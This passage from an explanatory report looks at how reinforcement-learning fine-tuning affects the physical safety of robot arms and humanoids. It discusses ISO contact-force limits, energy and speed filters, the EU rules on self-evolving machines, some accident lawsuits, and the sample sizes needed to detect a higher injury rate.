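If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second near a hand that could become trapped, the filter reduces the speed to 0.13. The arm also needs time to slow down. With the delay and braking from the earlier stopping-distance example, an arm 10 centimetres from the hand can move at no more than 0.65 metres per second and still slow to 0.26 in time. The formula uses relative speed, so a person moving towards the robot lowers the robot's safe speed.

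A KL bound does not keep contact force below an injury limit. Suppose a policy approaches a trapped hand at an average of 0.2 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A bound of 0.5 nats allows fine-tuning to raise the average to 0.3. For the UR10e, this raises the predicted force at the average speed from 212 to 318 newtons, which exceeds even the limit for brief contact.

*GentleHumanoid* (2025) builds a force limit into the policy. During training, the force threshold changes every five seconds and the policy receives its current value as an input, so the designers can choose a different limit for each task. Under DGUV's guide, however, testers measuring contact forces can rely only on limits that the control system enforces as designated safety functions. They must switch off any other limits or assume the highest possible force and speed. This rule excludes limits that a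 policy has only learned, and it would also exclude a KL bound.

### The 50 N and 60 N thresholds in research

The 50-newton threshold in *ContactRL* is lower than every force limit in the ISO table, but the paper takes it from research on modelling contact forces, not from the ISO specification. The threshold also doesn't account for contact area. IFA's guide also uses 50 newtons, but as the default force at which a robot detects a collision.

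For deployment, *ContactRL* adds a filter that limits the arm's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules, which is a speed of 0.80 metres per second for the 0.93-kilogram mass used in the paper. *ContactRL* states that this keeps the force within 50 newtons, but in the ISO model, 0.30 joules produces a force of 212 newtons on a trapped hand. Keeping the force within 50 newtons would require a limit of about 0.017 joules, or 0.19 metres per second. The forces measured in 360 trials with 12 volunteers stayed below 10 newtons, but the energy limit does not guarantee that forces will stay within 50 newtons.

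Pang and colleagues set their 60-newton threshold for the simulated ring-tracing probe, which never touches a person. The probe has a radius of 1.5 millimetres. If its tip were flat, 60 newtons would produce a pressure of about 850 N/cm², well above even the limits for brief contact with the hand. The probe would reach the sustained pressure limit for the back of the non-dominant hand at 13 newtons.

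### Rules for machines that learn

ISO 10218-2:2025, the second part of ISO's *Robotics* safety requirements, now includes the contact limits. According to Zanella and colleagues, its Annex M reproduces them unchanged. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance rather than requirements. The standard covers industrial workplaces and excludes consumer products, service robots and any setting open to the public, so it does not apply to household robots or pavement delivery robots.

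The standard has no separate clause on machine learning, but it treats the task program as part of the robot application that engineers must assess. Fine-tuning changes that program even if the arm stays the same. DGUV's guide recommends measuring contact forces again after a program change, which is a sensible rule for every new version of a policy.

The 2006 Machinery Directive still applies in the European Union. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition of the standard, describes the standard as one voluntary way to meet the directive's requirements. The directive's replacement, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, addresses learning directly. The text adopted in 2023 set its application date as 20 January 2027.

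The regulation requires an outside body to assess systems that perform safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This probably does not include a policy that only chooses movements while a conventional controller limits force and speed. The phrase also describes a policy that keeps learning after sale better than it describes one that developers fine-tune and then freeze. The regulation also requires any control system with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If software performs the safety functions, the machine must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and those records must remain available for a year.

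### Accident reports

A woman has sued Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its autonomous delivery robots knocked her down in the fall of 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). She was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University. *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026) cites a university police report that gives her age as 73. The cause of the collision and the company's responsibility remain allegations, and they don't show whether the robot used a learned policy, let alone one fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

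Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, also reports that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over an alleged collision. The alleged collision involved a vehicle, not a robot arm or humanoid.

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a private accident register, describes a worker who entered an industrial robot cell in 2018 to adjust a sensor. The worker watched the robots complete two cycles, then entered one robot's area during the third. The robot moved down and pushed the worker's head onto a fixture, killing the worker. The account is detailed but reveals little about the software, and it does not mention any learned policy. If the robot was repeating its usual movement, the danger came from a change in its surroundings, which a KL bound does not cover.

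None of these cases can be traced to reinforcement learning fine-tuning, but there are too few of them to show that no such accident has happened. Humanoids may also have spent little time near people. Agility Robotics did not unveil a humanoid designed to work close to people until September 2026, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry.

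Investigators would need the base policy, the fine-tuned policy and a log of what the robot sensed and did to link an injury to fine-tuning. They could then check whether the base policy would have made the same movement. Police and workplace reports are meant to record injuries and assign responsibility, so there is little reason to include this material in them, and companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep it private. It may also be lost over time. The Arizona lawsuit became news almost three years after the alleged collision, and a log kept for one year would have been deleted by then.

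Even a confirmed case would not show that fine-tuning made robots more dangerous overall. Researchers would need to compare accident rates, which requires knowing how many hours each policy ran near people. Suppose the base policy injures someone once every 10,000 hours and fine-tuning doubles that rate. Researchers would need about 230,000 hours with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 26 robots per policy running day and night for a year.
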